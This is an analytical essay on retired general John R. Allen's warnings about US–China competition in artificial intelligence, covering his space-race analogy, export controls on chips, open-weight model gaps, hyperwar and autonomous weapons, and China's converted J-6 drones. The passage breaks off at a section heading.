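# John R. Allen on US–China competition in artificial intelligence

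## Who is John R. Allen, and what prompted his warnings about AI and China?

John R. Allen is a retired four-star general of the United States Marine Corps. Since 2017 he has argued that artificial intelligence (AI) will redistribute power among states, and that the United States could lose its lead in the field to China. He was president of the Brookings Institution, a policy research organisation in Washington, from November 2017 to June 2022, and most of his writing on AI dates from those years. Darrell West, a Brookings political scientist who wrote a report and a book with Allen, defined AI as automated software that analyses data, text or images and makes intelligent decisions based on that analysis. He gave this definition in Brookings' *Policymaking and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a public conversation with both men.

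Well before he wrote about AI, Allen spent nearly three years as principal director of Asia-Pacific policy in the Office of the Secretary of Defense. There he worked on policy towards China and Taiwan and took part in the Six Party Talks on North Korea's nuclear programme, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences in *John Rutherford Allen*. From July 2011 to February 2013 he commanded NATO and US forces in Afghanistan, a coalition of 50 nations and, at its peak, nearly 150,000 troops. His degrees are in operations analysis, national security and strategic intelligence. This background lets him speak with authority about command, alliances and the Pentagon, but he is an informed layman on how the software works. He wrote his articles on autonomous weapons with Amir Husain, an AI entrepreneur.

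At Brookings he made AI a priority for the whole institution because, as he explained in the 2021 conversation, technology had often run ahead of policy by as much as seven to ten years. He resigned in June 2022 during a federal inquiry into whether he had lobbied illegally for Qatar. Suderman and Mustian reported in *Feds drop lobbying probe of retired general, lawyer says* (2023) that the Justice Department closed the inquiry in January 2023 without charges. Later that year he became a senior fellow at Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory, where he works on national security and technology. Since 2024 he has led a centre on technology and geopolitics at the US foundation of GLOBSEC, a security think tank. He also advises Microsoft on strategy.

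### The setting in 2016 and 2017

AI systems in those years were narrow, meaning each did one kind of task, but they were spreading through phones, cars and drones. In *The United States Can Be a World Leader in AI. Here's How* (2017), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) judged that machines able to do the full range of human intellectual work were "still far off". Most of the progress came from machine learning, in which software finds patterns in examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. In a September 2017 interview, *Highlighting Artificial Intelligence*, Paul Scharre, who directed the centre's technology programme, attributed the surge in AI to large collections of training data, processors that run many calculations in parallel, and better algorithms.

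*How artificial intelligence is transforming the world* (West and Allen, 2018) gives examples of AI from the period, including a German company's software that picked out lymph nodes in medical scans and the US military's Project Maven, which sifted surveillance video and alerted human analysts to anything suspicious. It also notes that Uber had suspended its driverless-car tests after one of its vehicles killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018. In a 2017 survey of 1,500 senior American business leaders, only 17 percent said they were familiar with AI. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, five months after Allen left Brookings, so he was extrapolating from systems that recognised images or played games.

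In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's subsidiary DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, an 18-time world champion at Go, a board game that people in China have played for thousands of years. More than 280 million people watched, most of them Chinese, according to Brookings' *US-China relations in the age of artificial intelligence*. In May 2017 AlphaGo beat the leading Chinese player, Ke Jie, at Wuzhen in China. Gregory C. Allen (a CNAS analyst, not the general) compared the Lee match to Sputnik, the Soviet satellite of 1957. Sputnik frightened Americans because it showed them that rocketry was decisive and that they were behind in it. In *China's Artificial Intelligence Strategy Poses a Credible Threat to U.S. Tech Leadership*, he argued that AlphaGo showed China's leaders the same two things about AI.

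The dates fit this comparison, though it may be too simple, since a large government plan has more than one cause. In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. According to the Brookings study, the plan called for China to close the gap in AI technology and its uses by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025, and lead the world by 2030.

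American commentators were not always careful with these targets. Gregory Allen wrote that China meant to lead the world by 2025, but the target was 2030. West and Allen described the plan's best-known figure inconsistently within one report. In their passage on national security, they write that the plan aims at a domestic AI industry "worth almost $150 billion" by 2030, but in their passage on economic growth, they write that China has a goal of "investing $150 billion in AI". The first describes the size of an industry and the second describes state spending, so a reader who saw only the growth passage would overestimate what Beijing had committed. According to Gregory Allen, Beijing had not yet announced a total for the strategy, though he thought it was clearly in the billions.

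Russian president Vladimir Putin told an audience of schoolchildren about AI: "Whoever becomes the leader in this sphere will become the ruler of the ..." *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) dates the remark to early September 2017. Elon Musk responded on Twitter that national competition for AI superiority was the most likely cause of a third world war. Allen and Husain quoted Putin that November, conceding that he could be accused of hyperbole but insisting that there was truth in the line. The remark is weak evidence about Russia, because it was a prediction and included no information about laboratories or budgets. But it gave American writers a quotation to express a worry that some in the Pentagon already shared. In 2014, Chuck Hagel, then defence secretary, had set out the idea that AI would define the next generation of warfare. *US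 risks losing artificial intelligence arms race to China and Russia* (Cohen, 2017) reported that Robert Work, until recently deputy secretary of defence, was speaking of another "Sputnik moment".

Allen used two terms from this debate, *great-power competition* and *arms race*, throughout his writing. Great-power competition is rivalry between the strongest states for military, economic and political advantage. Under Donald Trump, who took office in January 2017, it became "the organizing principle of American foreign policy", in the words of the Brookings study of US–China relations, and officials and commentators began to describe AI as an arms race.

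*Dual-use technology* serves both civilian and military purposes. Gregory Allen gave the example of face recognition, which Snapchat used to let teenagers send each other funny pictures and the authorities in Shenzhen used to show jaywalkers' names and faces on a street screen. He expected a Chinese test facility to be able to run a luxury self-driving car one week and a self-driving tank the next. West and John R. Allen also wrote that developers could quickly adapt AI research from one part of society for use in security.

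If that is right, a country's universities, start-ups and visa rules become defence matters, which is why Allen, a general, wrote about green cards and tax breaks. But the commercial leader may not get a lasting military lead. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* argues that military uses that grow easily out of commercial AI could spread quickly to many countries, leaving the pioneer with little advantage. The pioneer would gain more if military AI were hard to build from commercial parts.

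### What Allen wrote, and with whom

Allen wrote most of his main texts on AI with someone else:

- July 2017: "On Hyperwar", in the US Naval Institute's magazine *Proceedings*, by Allen and Husain. *Hyperwar* is their word for war in which machines make most decisions. C4ISRNET, in *Emerging hyperwar signals AI-fueled, machine-waged future of conflict* (2017), followed it up with an interview with Husain.
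- November 2017: *The Next Space Race Is Artificial Intelligence*, by Allen and Husain, in *Foreign Policy*, a warning that the United States might lose a technological race.
- January 2018: *Trump's 1st State of the Union*, for Brookings, by Allen alone.
- April 2018: *How artificial intelligence is transforming the world*, by West and Allen.
- August 2018: *AI Will Change the Balance of Power*, for the U.S. Naval Institute, again in *Proceedings* and again by Allen and Husain.
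- 2020: *Turning Point*, by West and Allen, a book on AI policy. Both men discussed its themes that August in a webinar, Brookings' *Why the World Is at a Turning Point with Artificial Intelligence* (2020).
- December 2020: *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI*, by Fu and Allen, in the magazine *Noema*. This is a pair of separate essays on unofficial talks about military AI. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, wrote one and Allen the other.
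- April 2021: Allen's spoken remarks in the Brookings conversation with West.
- 2021: *AI Will Change War*, by Allen and Husain, from a joint talk for a US Defense Department programme.

Allen's own views are easiest to identify in the State of the Union commentary, his half of the *Noema* piece and his spoken remarks. The central thesis can safely be attributed to him, because he wrote in the commentary, which had no co-author, that AI would "rapidly redistribute the division of power in the world" and that without the president's full support the country would cede the field to competitors, "chief among them China". The technical details in his articles with Husain are harder to attribute to him, as is much of *Turning Point*, since Allen remarked in 2021 that West "did so much work on it".

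### The SparkCognition interest

Husain founded SparkCognition, an AI company in Austin, Texas, and was its chief executive until the end of 2023. Allen joined its board in June 2016, more than a year before either of the 2017 articles. At the time, the firm sold software that learned from sensor and network data to predict equipment failures and detect cyberattacks. When it announced his appointment, SparkCognition (2016) quoted Allen as calling its work "a national asset".

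SparkCognition later moved into defence, and hyperwar, which Allen had presented to naval officers as strategic analysis, became part of its sales pitch. When Robert Work joined its advisory board, the company's announcement described its advance into the defence sector and quoted Husain as saying that Work would help refine "our concept of Hyperwar". Allen also sat on the board of the subsidiary that SparkCognition set up to sell to government agencies, as GovConWire reported in *SparkCognition Launches Government-Focused AI Subsidiary With DoD Vets as Board Members*.

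He was also an inventor for the firm. In September 2017, two months before the *Foreign Policy* article, SparkCognition applied for a patent on sensors that a drone could scatter from the air. The company owns the patent, *Aerially dispersible massively distributed sensorlet system* (2019), which lists Husain and Allen as the inventors. A year after the application, the two men received patents on a seagoing mothership for quadcopters and on a drone boat that could spot and shoot down aircraft, which Defense One covered in *Retired Marine Four-Star Patents Jet-Killing Drone Boat* (2018). They share five AI-related patents in all.

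Most of Allen's articles disclosed the board seat. It appeared in the author notes to the State of the Union commentary, the April 2018 report, the August 2018 article and the Gulf News reprint of the space-race article, titled *The next space race is artificial intelligence*. The notes to the two Brookings texts also listed his advisory role at another firm, Amida Technology, and included the sentence "Both companies work in fields discussed in this piece". The April report acknowledged funding from Amazon.

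None of these four notes mentioned Allen's patents or patent applications, or gave his pay or any shareholding. The note to his *Noema* essay listed his Brookings post and his military commands but no company. SparkCognition renamed itself Avathon in 2024, and Avathon's *General John R. Allen (Ret)* still lists him as a board member, so he was presumably still on the board when the essay appeared.

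Allen and Husain asked Washington for more public money for AI research, support for small businesses specialising in AI, and a limited tax holiday for AI start-ups. A company like SparkCognition stood to gain from much of that, and from a defence department that believed hyperwar was coming. Readers can reasonably keep this in mind when judging their estimate of the threat, and even more so their choice of remedies. The $150 billion error, for example, helps the case for spending, although the correct version appears elsewhere in the same report, which suggests carelessness more than design.

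None of this refutes Allen's warnings. China did publish its plan, including the dates. In a column that the Lifeboat Foundation reposted as *Hyperwar Ascendant*, Husain dates his work with Allen on hyperwar to 2015. That would put the idea before Allen's board seat, but it rests on Husain's word. Others raised the same alarm, though some had commercial ties of their own. Work also joined SparkCognition, and Eric Schmidt, who warned in late 2017 that unchallenged American technological supremacy was over, chaired Google's parent company. Gregory Allen, who wrote from a think tank, is a more independent source, and he went further than John Allen. He thought China would probably dominate AI unless US policy changed massively. A sales motive also does not explain why John Allen spent fifteen months in talks with Chinese experts about limiting the kind of weapon his own company hoped to sell.

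## Why did Allen call AI the next space race, and what did he want Washington to do?

The article that made the comparison appeared in *Foreign Policy* on 3 November 2017. It opens with Lyndon Johnson, who as Senate majority leader in the late 1950s had predicted that the winner of the space race would gain "control, total control, over the Earth". Allen and Husain set Putin's line about AI beside Johnson's and then argued, more or less, as follows:

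1. AI will transform warfare and give an advantage in most of the economy, so the country that leads in it will gain both military and economic power.
2. The United States invented AI and has the best record in it, but its "global competitors are on our heels".
3. The country won the last contest of this sort by treating it as a national purpose.
4. It therefore needs the same "fierce focus" again, or it risks losing "a lot more than pride".

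Few people in the debate disputed the first premise, at least in a weak form. The evidence for the second was mixed. Allen and Husain pointed out that China was publishing more papers on deep learning, the kind of machine learning behind most recent progress, and was ahead in supercomputers. China did have the world's two fastest supercomputers that month, but an American machine, Summit, took first place in June 2018. Paper counts are a poor measure of quality. Their Russian example was weaker, showing ambition at most. They wrote that Russia was developing a fighter, the MiG-41, which AI could control at up to Mach 6, six times the speed of sound. But Rostec, the Russian state arms group, announced only in January 2021 that the aircraft had reached the development stage, and by mid-2025 Russia had shown no prototype.

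Johnson was wrong, and the article partly admits this problem with its third premise. The United States reached the moon but did not gain control of the Earth, and the Soviet Union remained a nuclear superpower for another two decades. Allen and Husain's concession that Putin's claim was hyperbole covered Johnson's too. If victory in space brought prestige, satellites and a generation of engineers, the precedent suggests that victory in AI would bring gains of about that size, not rule over the world.

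### Does the comparison with the space race hold?

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, cited the article in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* and doubted the comparison with the space race. He classed AI as an "enabler", closer to electricity or the internal combustion engine than to a missile. Two governments raced to the moon for national purposes, and everyone could see when one of them got there. Commercial demand drives AI, so companies and countries all over the world compete in it. Horowitz thought a better parallel was the late nineteenth century, when Britain, Germany, France, Japan and the United States competed in steel, chemicals and electricity. Nobody won the race for electricity, since a country gained by wiring its own factories and cities, whoever had built the first generator.

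Later writers have made similar points. The Stimson Center, in *Beyond the Space Race*, questioned whether AI has a finish line. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, counted at least five separate races between the two countries. They gave the United States perhaps a narrow lead in innovation. They thought its position was far more precarious in three others: getting AI into the economy, getting it into national security organisations, and supplying the technology the rest of the world builds on.

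Allen's view has a decent defense, and much of it comes from Horowitz. A contest without a finish line can still reward whoever moves early. Software that coordinates a whole battle at machine speed has no obvious civilian counterpart, so a rival would have to steal it or develop it independently. The computing power needed to train the best systems might also cost more than all but the richest countries can afford. Some military advantages have also lasted. Britain invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but used its planes mainly as spotters for battleships, while the United States and Japan turned the carrier into a mobile airfield. The Soviet Union then tried for decades to copy carrier warfare and failed.

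The carrier example fits Allen's conclusion better than it fits his evidence, though. The inventor lost that contest to the navies that reorganised themselves around the invention. That is a reason to worry less about patents and paper counts and more about whether the Pentagon could change how it fights.

A lead could also widen if AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors. Horowitz thought it unlikely that one country would get so far ahead that others could not catch up, and the public record since then fits his view. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long *open-weight* models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, took to match the scores of the best proprietary models. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind at its release in 2024. China's DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and two models from the Chinese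 company Moonshot, Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, were 95 and 64 days behind in the second half of 2026. These figures do not show a widening gap, but they cover only publicly available models, and the laboratories may have had better ones in private.

Horowitz conceded that an imprecise analogy could still be useful if it prompted officials to act. The analogy did catch on. In July 2025 the Trump administration published an AI Action Plan titled "Winning the AI Race". According to *The Myth of the AI Race* in Foreign Affairs, the government now treats AI as a contest with one finish line and one winner, as it once treated space.

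### A national strategy, and the money and people for it

The 2017 article mostly proposed changes to patents, grants, visas and taxes. These were meant to address four problems it identified: American openness made research easy to copy, regulation let foreign competitors take export markets, public funding was too low, and China was attracting better talent. Despite its references to the moon, the article proposed nothing like the Apollo programme and set no goal, deadline or budget.

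Allen wrote more expansively on his own almost three months later, in a Brookings commentary on Trump's State of the Union address. He predicted that AI would influence America and the world more than the Manhattan Project, the Marshall Plan or the space programme. He called for "a clear national commitment" from the president and complained that the government "lacks the basic capacity to develop AI policy". He wanted the government to work with companies to both promote and supervise the technology, noting that the "U.S. government alone did not put a man on the moon".

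The April 2018 report proposed a response to the complaint about capacity. West and Allen backed a bill before Congress that would have created a federal advisory committee on AI, with 540 days to report. They wanted the deadline cut to 180 days because the field was moving so fast.

Washington slowly produced most of the strategies and committees Allen had asked for. In February 2019 the White House launched the American AI Initiative, which Foreign Policy (2019) credited with "a comprehensive vision for American leadership in AI". Congress had already set up a National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which issued an interim report in November 2019, after about fifteen months. A standing advisory committee of the kind West and Allen wanted got its first members in April 2022, four years after their report. It is hard to say how much Allen influenced these decisions, since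 Eric Schmidt and others were pressing for a national strategy in the same month as the *Foreign Policy* article.

It is also debatable whether Allen was right to want a national strategy. Horowitz pointed out that the Soviet system had been good at perfecting or adopting technologies but poor at inventing them, while open markets had made the United States innovative. He suggested that the government might pay for basic research, leave most of the economy to market incentives, and take firmer control only in defence. Allen's requests mostly fit that division of labour, though his rhetoric does not.

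Federal funding has been uneven. West and Allen wrote, citing OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, that the federal government invested only $1.1 billion in unclassified AI technology. They added that China spent far more but gave no Chinese figure. In 2022 Congress passed the CHIPS and Science Act, with about $52 billion for the semiconductor industry, a much larger intervention than anything in the 2017 article. But in 2025 the Trump administration proposed cutting the budget of the National Science Foundation, a main funder of university computer science, by more than half. Allen and Husain had complained about similar proposals in Trump's first term. The companies that build the leading American models have relied mostly on private capital, which the article barely covered.

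Washington went against Allen and Husain's advice on talent. They had written, "Give more green cards, not fewer," meaning permanent residence for AI experts. Congress did not raise the limits on green cards. President Biden ordered agencies in 2023 to make visas easier to get for people with AI skills, but Trump revoked that order in January 2025 and that September imposed a $100,000 fee on new applications for the main visa for skilled workers.

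Faster patents, the first remedy on their list, would do little to stop the kind of copying now being reported. In 2017 the worry was that foreigners read American papers and watched American lectures. According to a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's select committee on China (2026), federal investigations found that major Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts and proxy networks to collect the outputs of American models and reproduce their abilities.

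### Did export limits create rivals?

Allen and Husain's second problem deserves the closest look, because Washington has since gone much further in the direction they warned against. Their claim was that when the United States refuses to sell something, somebody else sells it. Limits on encryption and basic processors "only led international competitors to fulfill demand". When Saudi Arabia, Pakistan, the United Arab Emirates and Turkey asked for drones, Washington delayed or refused, and America lost almost all of those markets to Chinese exports and local manufacturers. (The Gulf News reprint, published in Dubai, leaves out the names of the four countries and credits the *Washington Post*.)

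The drone example is fairly convincing. Turkey, unable to buy armed American drones, built its own and now exports them widely. But export limits cannot fully explain Chinese success. The House committees describe how DJI, a Chinese maker of small drones, flooded the American market until police forces, farmers and power companies depended on its products. Export rules don't limit American firms' sales at home, so DJI succeeded there because its drones were cheap and worked.

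Computer chips have become the big test of this argument. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, and it tightened the rules a year later. A good programmer anywhere can write encryption software from published mathematics, but the most advanced AI chips come mainly from one manufacturer in Taiwan, which relies on machines that only one Dutch company makes. Foreign competitors will therefore take much longer to "fulfill demand" for chips than for encryption, and until they do, Chinese buyers will not get all the chips they want.

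Some of the evidence favours Allen and Husain. Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the American chip designer Nvidia, said in May 2025 that his company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 percent to 50 percent in about four years. He called the controls a failure, though he had a commercial interest in selling chips to China. Semafor's *US should prepare for possibility of losing AI race to China* (2025) also reported two analysts' view that progress at Huawei, which makes AI chips, and at DeepSeek was narrowing the gap fast. Johnson (2026) noted in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that China was still building up its own AI chip industry. Restrictions also do not always stop a company from advancing. Washington put Zhipu, a Chinese AI developer, on its Entity List, which bars American firms from supplying it without a licence. In September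 2026, according to the House report, the US government's standards institute nonetheless judged Zhipu's newest model the most capable open-weight model yet at cyber operations.

There are two reasons to discount this. First, China's 2015 industrial plan, Made in China 2025, already aimed at self-sufficiency in semiconductors, so the 2022 controls probably sped up an effort that would have happened anyway. Second, Chinese developers still want American chips. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. In *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* (2026), CBS News reported concern that China was getting access to Nvidia's chips by renting time on them in South-East Asian data centres. Few companies would do this if Chinese substitutes were good and plentiful.

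The newest American rule is meant to stop such renting. It took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's note to clients. Under the rule, published as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to an overseas data centre that supplies large amounts of computing power to companies from China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Sellers and data centres must check who owns their customers. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a high risk of diversion, though American-owned companies there are exempt if the exporter files reports. It is too early to know whether these measures work.

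The same document formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era plan to control chip sales across most of the world, which the department never enforced. The repeal is closer to what Allen and Husain wanted. Their examples were all friendly countries that Washington had turned away, so the most sensible reading of their advice is to sell to partners and withhold only from rivals. The Trump administration has argued much the same. *The Real AI Race*, in Foreign Affairs, recounts that in May 2025 David Sacks, the administration's AI adviser, cited the need "to win the AI race" when he defended chip sales to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, two of the four countries in the drone example.

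That policy is weakened by the fact that computing power can be used remotely. A drone sold to a partner has to be shipped to reach anyone else, but a data centre in Malaysia can serve a customer in Shanghai within seconds. The 2017 article understandably did not foresee this. A more serious gap is that Allen and Husain counted only the sales lost to export limits and did not consider what delaying a rival might be worth. If leadership in AI is as decisive as they assume in their first premise, even a year's delay would justify a lot of lost business. We can't know how good Chinese models would have been with free access to Nvidia's chips. But the renting and Liang's complaint both suggest that the controls have slowed Chinese developers, while Huawei's growth suggests that the effect will wear off.

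### Who leads in late 2026?

American companies still have the best models. On 3 December 2026 Raschka put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at the top of an index of model ability, with a score of 368. The best open-weight model, meaning one that anyone can download, was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro. It scored 337, which an earlier Claude model had reached 93 days before. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind the frontier. By this measure, China is about three months behind the best American models but about three months ahead of the United States in open-weight ones.

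Other measurements give longer gaps. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the best open-weight models had lagged closed ones by four months on average since January 2026. An earlier analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, found that open models were four to six months behind on tests with public questions and eight to ten months behind on tests with secret ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the public scores may understate the gap. Even ten months is not the kind of lead the United States had in space after 1969.

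China's position in open models is recent. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) includes a timeline of important releases. The entries for 2023 come from Meta and the French company Mistral, while all four entries for 2026 come from the Chinese companies Zhipu and Moonshot.

The House committees found that businesses across the American economy already widely use Chinese open-weight models, because the models are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reported that the committees' examples were Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. According to *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), a summary of the report by the small news site Bot Mutiny, Airbnb runs adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on American servers, and one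 assistant built on them handles roughly 80,000 customer exchanges a day. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer anything.

That last detail makes it hard to say what China has won, since a free download brings in no revenue and a company can run it without sending data to China. The two committee chairmen, both Republicans, see a repeat of Huawei, whose cheap network equipment spread through rural America until Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it and similar Chinese gear. They note that some newer Chinese licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. The chairmen had reason to stress the danger because they were arguing for restrictions, but Allen and Husain described the same pattern for drones, in which cheap and adequate products take over a market.

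The chairmen's remedies include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and building an American open-weight alternative. Congress was already moving in that direction in September 2026, when it advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). By contrast, the first problem Allen and Husain listed in 2017 was that Americans gave away too much of their work.

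## What did Allen expect China's military to do with AI?

Allen expected China to build weapons that find and attack targets without waiting for a person, and to use them with fewer qualms than the United States. He thought this would matter because the faster side usually wins.

Allen's argument rests on a model of combat called the OODA loop, short for observe, orient, decide, act. John Boyd, an American fighter pilot who became a military theorist, used it to describe how a pilot or commander responds to events. The pilot or commander takes in what is happening, makes sense of it, chooses a response and carries it out, then starts again with the new situation. In the popular version of the theory, whoever completes the loop faster leaves the opponent reacting to a situation that has already changed.

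Allen and Husain thought hyperwar would happen when software took over most of the OODA loop. Their July 2017 article described it as "AI-fueled, machine-waged conflict", a phrase C4ISRNET quoted in its coverage. In the book *Hyperwar*, which SparkCognition's own press published, Husain and Allen defined it as a type of conflict in which "human decision-making is almost entirely absent" from the loop, so that each cycle becomes nearly instantaneous. People would set broad aims, and machines would plan, carry out and adjust the mission.

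They expected autonomous machines to have several advantages. Software doesn't make worse decisions from fatigue, as a commander does, and an army can copy it onto cheap hardware as often as it likes. Machines could bring a small force together at one point before the defenders could reinforce it, and then scatter it again. A drone that carries its own software keeps working when the enemy jams its radio link. Robots need energy and ammunition but no food, and nobody has to risk a medical team to rescue one.

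To illustrate with invented numbers, if one side needs five minutes of human approval before each action and the other side's machines complete a whole cycle in five seconds, the automated side can act 60 times for each reply.

That figure is an upper limit, because the example leaves out most of what slows down a real battle. A destroyer with 96 missile tubes that fired one missile per cycle would run out in eight minutes. If a missile takes ten minutes to reach its target, launching it sooner doesn't shorten the flight. If the automated side has bad data and mistakes fishing boats for warships, it can repeat the mistake 60 times before anyone checks, and a clever opponent will use decoys to encourage such mistakes. Faster decisions therefore help most when deciding is the slow step.

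Husain acknowledged some of this in an interview with Fifth Domain, carried by C4ISRNET. He said that reducing human control too far, too soon would compromise safety, but that keeping too much of it would leave a force vulnerable to "tight enemy OODA loops". He thought a person might still have to pull the trigger for the foreseeable future, especially in small conflicts.

### Old fighters turned into drones

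Allen and Husain made their most concrete claim about China's forces in August 2018, in the U.S. Naval Institute's magazine. They wrote that China's air force had for years been converting J-6 and J-7 fighters, its versions of the Soviet MiG-19 and MiG-21, into "autonomous drones". They admitted that the purpose was unclear. The drones might be a first wave to saturate enemy air defences or, in a "more fanciful" theory, might fight other aircraft. Their larger point was that a rival with a large, ageing force could cheaply upgrade whole aircraft, much as the US Air Force had made unguided bombs precise by bolting on a guidance kit, and could do so faster than American procurement could respond.

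They were right about the conversions and probably right about the first wave. Lague reported for Reuters in March 2026 that the Mitchell Institute for Aerospace Studies had used satellite images to identify converted J-6s at six air bases close to the Taiwan Strait. Michael Dahm, a former naval intelligence officer at the institute, estimated that China had put 200 or more there and had converted more than 500 in all. The institute belongs to an association that promotes American air power, so it has some interest in emphasizing the threat, but other counts are broadly similar. Chinese media reported 300 in 2016, and a 2022 study put the possible total at 580.

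The evidence for individual aircraft is weaker than these totals suggest. Aita (2026), in *Satellite Imagery Suggests a New Operational Concept for China's Airpower*, a paper from Japan's defence research institute, found what appear to be J-6s parked beside modern J-16 fighters at Longtian, on the coast, and many more at an inland airfield. An air force seems to have little reason to keep 1960s fighters at a front-line base unless they have a special job. But satellite images do not show whether a particular jet still needs a pilot, and Aita assumes that pilots flew these to the coast. His suggestion that they are meant for one-way attacks is a hypothesis. There is less evidence for the J-7. In September 2025, The Aviationist's *China's Legacy J-6 Converted Into UAV Shown Publicly for the First Time* (2025) noted that no images of an unmanned version had appeared.

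The word "autonomous" is the weak part of the claim. China showed a converted J-6 at the Changchun air show that month. According to its information board, which Lague describes, engineers had removed the cannons and fitted an automatic flight control system and navigation that matches the terrain below to a stored map. The drone first flew successfully in 1995, more than twenty years before Allen and Husain wrote about it. Dahm expects China to use the jets more like cruise missiles than like autonomous or remotely piloted drones, flying them into their targets in the first hours of an attack.

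The conversions therefore support the argument about cheap upgrades but are weak evidence about AI. The Mitchell Institute's *J-6 Technical Data* lists a payload of 1,102 pounds (500 kilograms) and a combat range of 367 nautical miles, several times the width of the strait. Peter Layton, a retired Australian air force officer, told Lague that the small interceptor drones Ukraine uses against Russia could not stop such a jet, and that each jet "would need a proper expensive missile". An obsolete fighter with a 1990s autopilot can therefore deplete a defender's missile stocks. Husain speculated in 2017 that an old fighter with no cockpit and good software might match a newer one with a pilot, but nothing China has shown of the J-6 suggests that it could.

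### Is China readier to take people out of the loop?

In the April 2018 report, West and Allen wrote that while Americans argued over the ethics of using lethal autonomous systems, the Chinese and Russians were "not nearly so mired in this debate". They said the United States should expect to defend itself against such weapons at hyperwar speed, and that where the West placed "humans in the loop" would ultimately decide whether it could compete.

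They gave no evidence about Chinese attitudes to these weapons. The Chinese examples that follow are the 2017 industrial plan, a Baidu application that finds missing people, and Shenzhen's subsidies for AI laboratories. These support only the undisputed point that China was investing in AI.

China has since built a good deal of the hardware Allen had in mind. In March 2026 state television demonstrated Atlas, a system that launches a swarm of drones from a ground vehicle under the direction of a separate command vehicle. In November 2026 China publicised the GJ-11, a flying-wing stealth drone. *China Lifts The Veil On Its GJ-11 Mysterious Dragon Stealth UCAV* (Newdick, 2026) reports that Beijing advertised the aircraft's first live-fire strike and its ability to work with piloted J-16 and J-20 fighters.

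China is also developing software to run such forces. A state aerospace company designed a system called Hongshan to link drones, ground vehicles and boats, according to the state-run Global Times. Liang Rui (2026), in *Upgraded China-made autonomous mission management system to debut at Airshow China 2026*, wrote that the original version, shown in 2024, focused on coordinated swarm flights. The upgraded version is supposed to use AI to handle several tasks at once, including defence against enemy drones. This is close to what Allen and Husain described in 2017, but the account comes from a state-run newspaper's preview of a trade show and may overstate what the system can do.

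In September 2026, China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned defence company, urged some caution in an article published through one of its research institutes. According to Liang Rui (2026), in *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors*, the institute warned that hundreds of drones flying together may look impressive without being effective in combat. The institute described China as moving from isolated experiments and small demonstrations towards large-scale use, which implies that large-scale use was still some way off.

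The Pentagon's latest annual report on China, published in December 2025, also describes a broad effort. It found that in 2024 China invested in AI for unmanned systems, intelligence gathering, decision-making assistance, cyber operations and information campaigns, according to DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China's military notes Beijing's progress on LLMs* (2025). Most of these uses help people do their jobs. The Pentagon expected large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to help write code for cyber operations, answer commanders' questions and produce propaganda. The Department of War's report, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), adds that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) has tried to apply its observations of autonomous platforms in Ukraine to its forces and training.

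The contrast West and Allen draw depends on whether an army will let a drone choose its own target. Investments and product displays can show what the army is acquiring, but not whether it will allow this.

Chinese military writing bears on that more directly, and it contains plenty of doubt. Chinese defence experts have worried about poor data and AI systems that commanders could not trust. The PLA has not fought a major war since 1979, so it has little combat data. According to The Star's *How quickly is China learning from the Ukraine war's latest drone tactics?* (2026), China studies the war in Ukraine more systematically than any other outside power but is limited by not fighting in it. China also still borrows from abroad. Baptista (2026), in *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*, reported that Chinese researchers had used models from OpenAI and Anthropic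 to train AI for defence.

The Communist Party's control of the army further complicates Allen's prediction. In November 2026 writers in PLA Daily, the army's newspaper, argued that drone warfare had become too fast for the Chinese chain of command. They cited as a model Delta, the Ukrainian system that gives front-line units a shared live picture of the battlefield. DroneXL's *China's PLA Studies Ukraine's Delta, but Its Officers Still Ask First* (2026) reported that American analysts doubted the party would let officers make combat decisions themselves. The Department of War also noted that the military reforms Beijing announced in July 2024 focused on political discipline as well as modernisation.

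Distrust of officers could make the party either less or more willing to let software choose targets. Leaders who will not let a captain choose a target may be even less willing to leave the choice to software that their own experts call unreliable. But software has no political ambitions and follows the rules that headquarters gave it, so a party worried about loyalty might prefer it to the captain. The public evidence doesn't settle which concern will matter more. West and Allen stated as fact that China is more willing than the United States to remove people from the decision to kill. The evidence doesn't show that, though it does show that China wants faster decisions and is buying machines for that purpose.

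### Does the faster side win?

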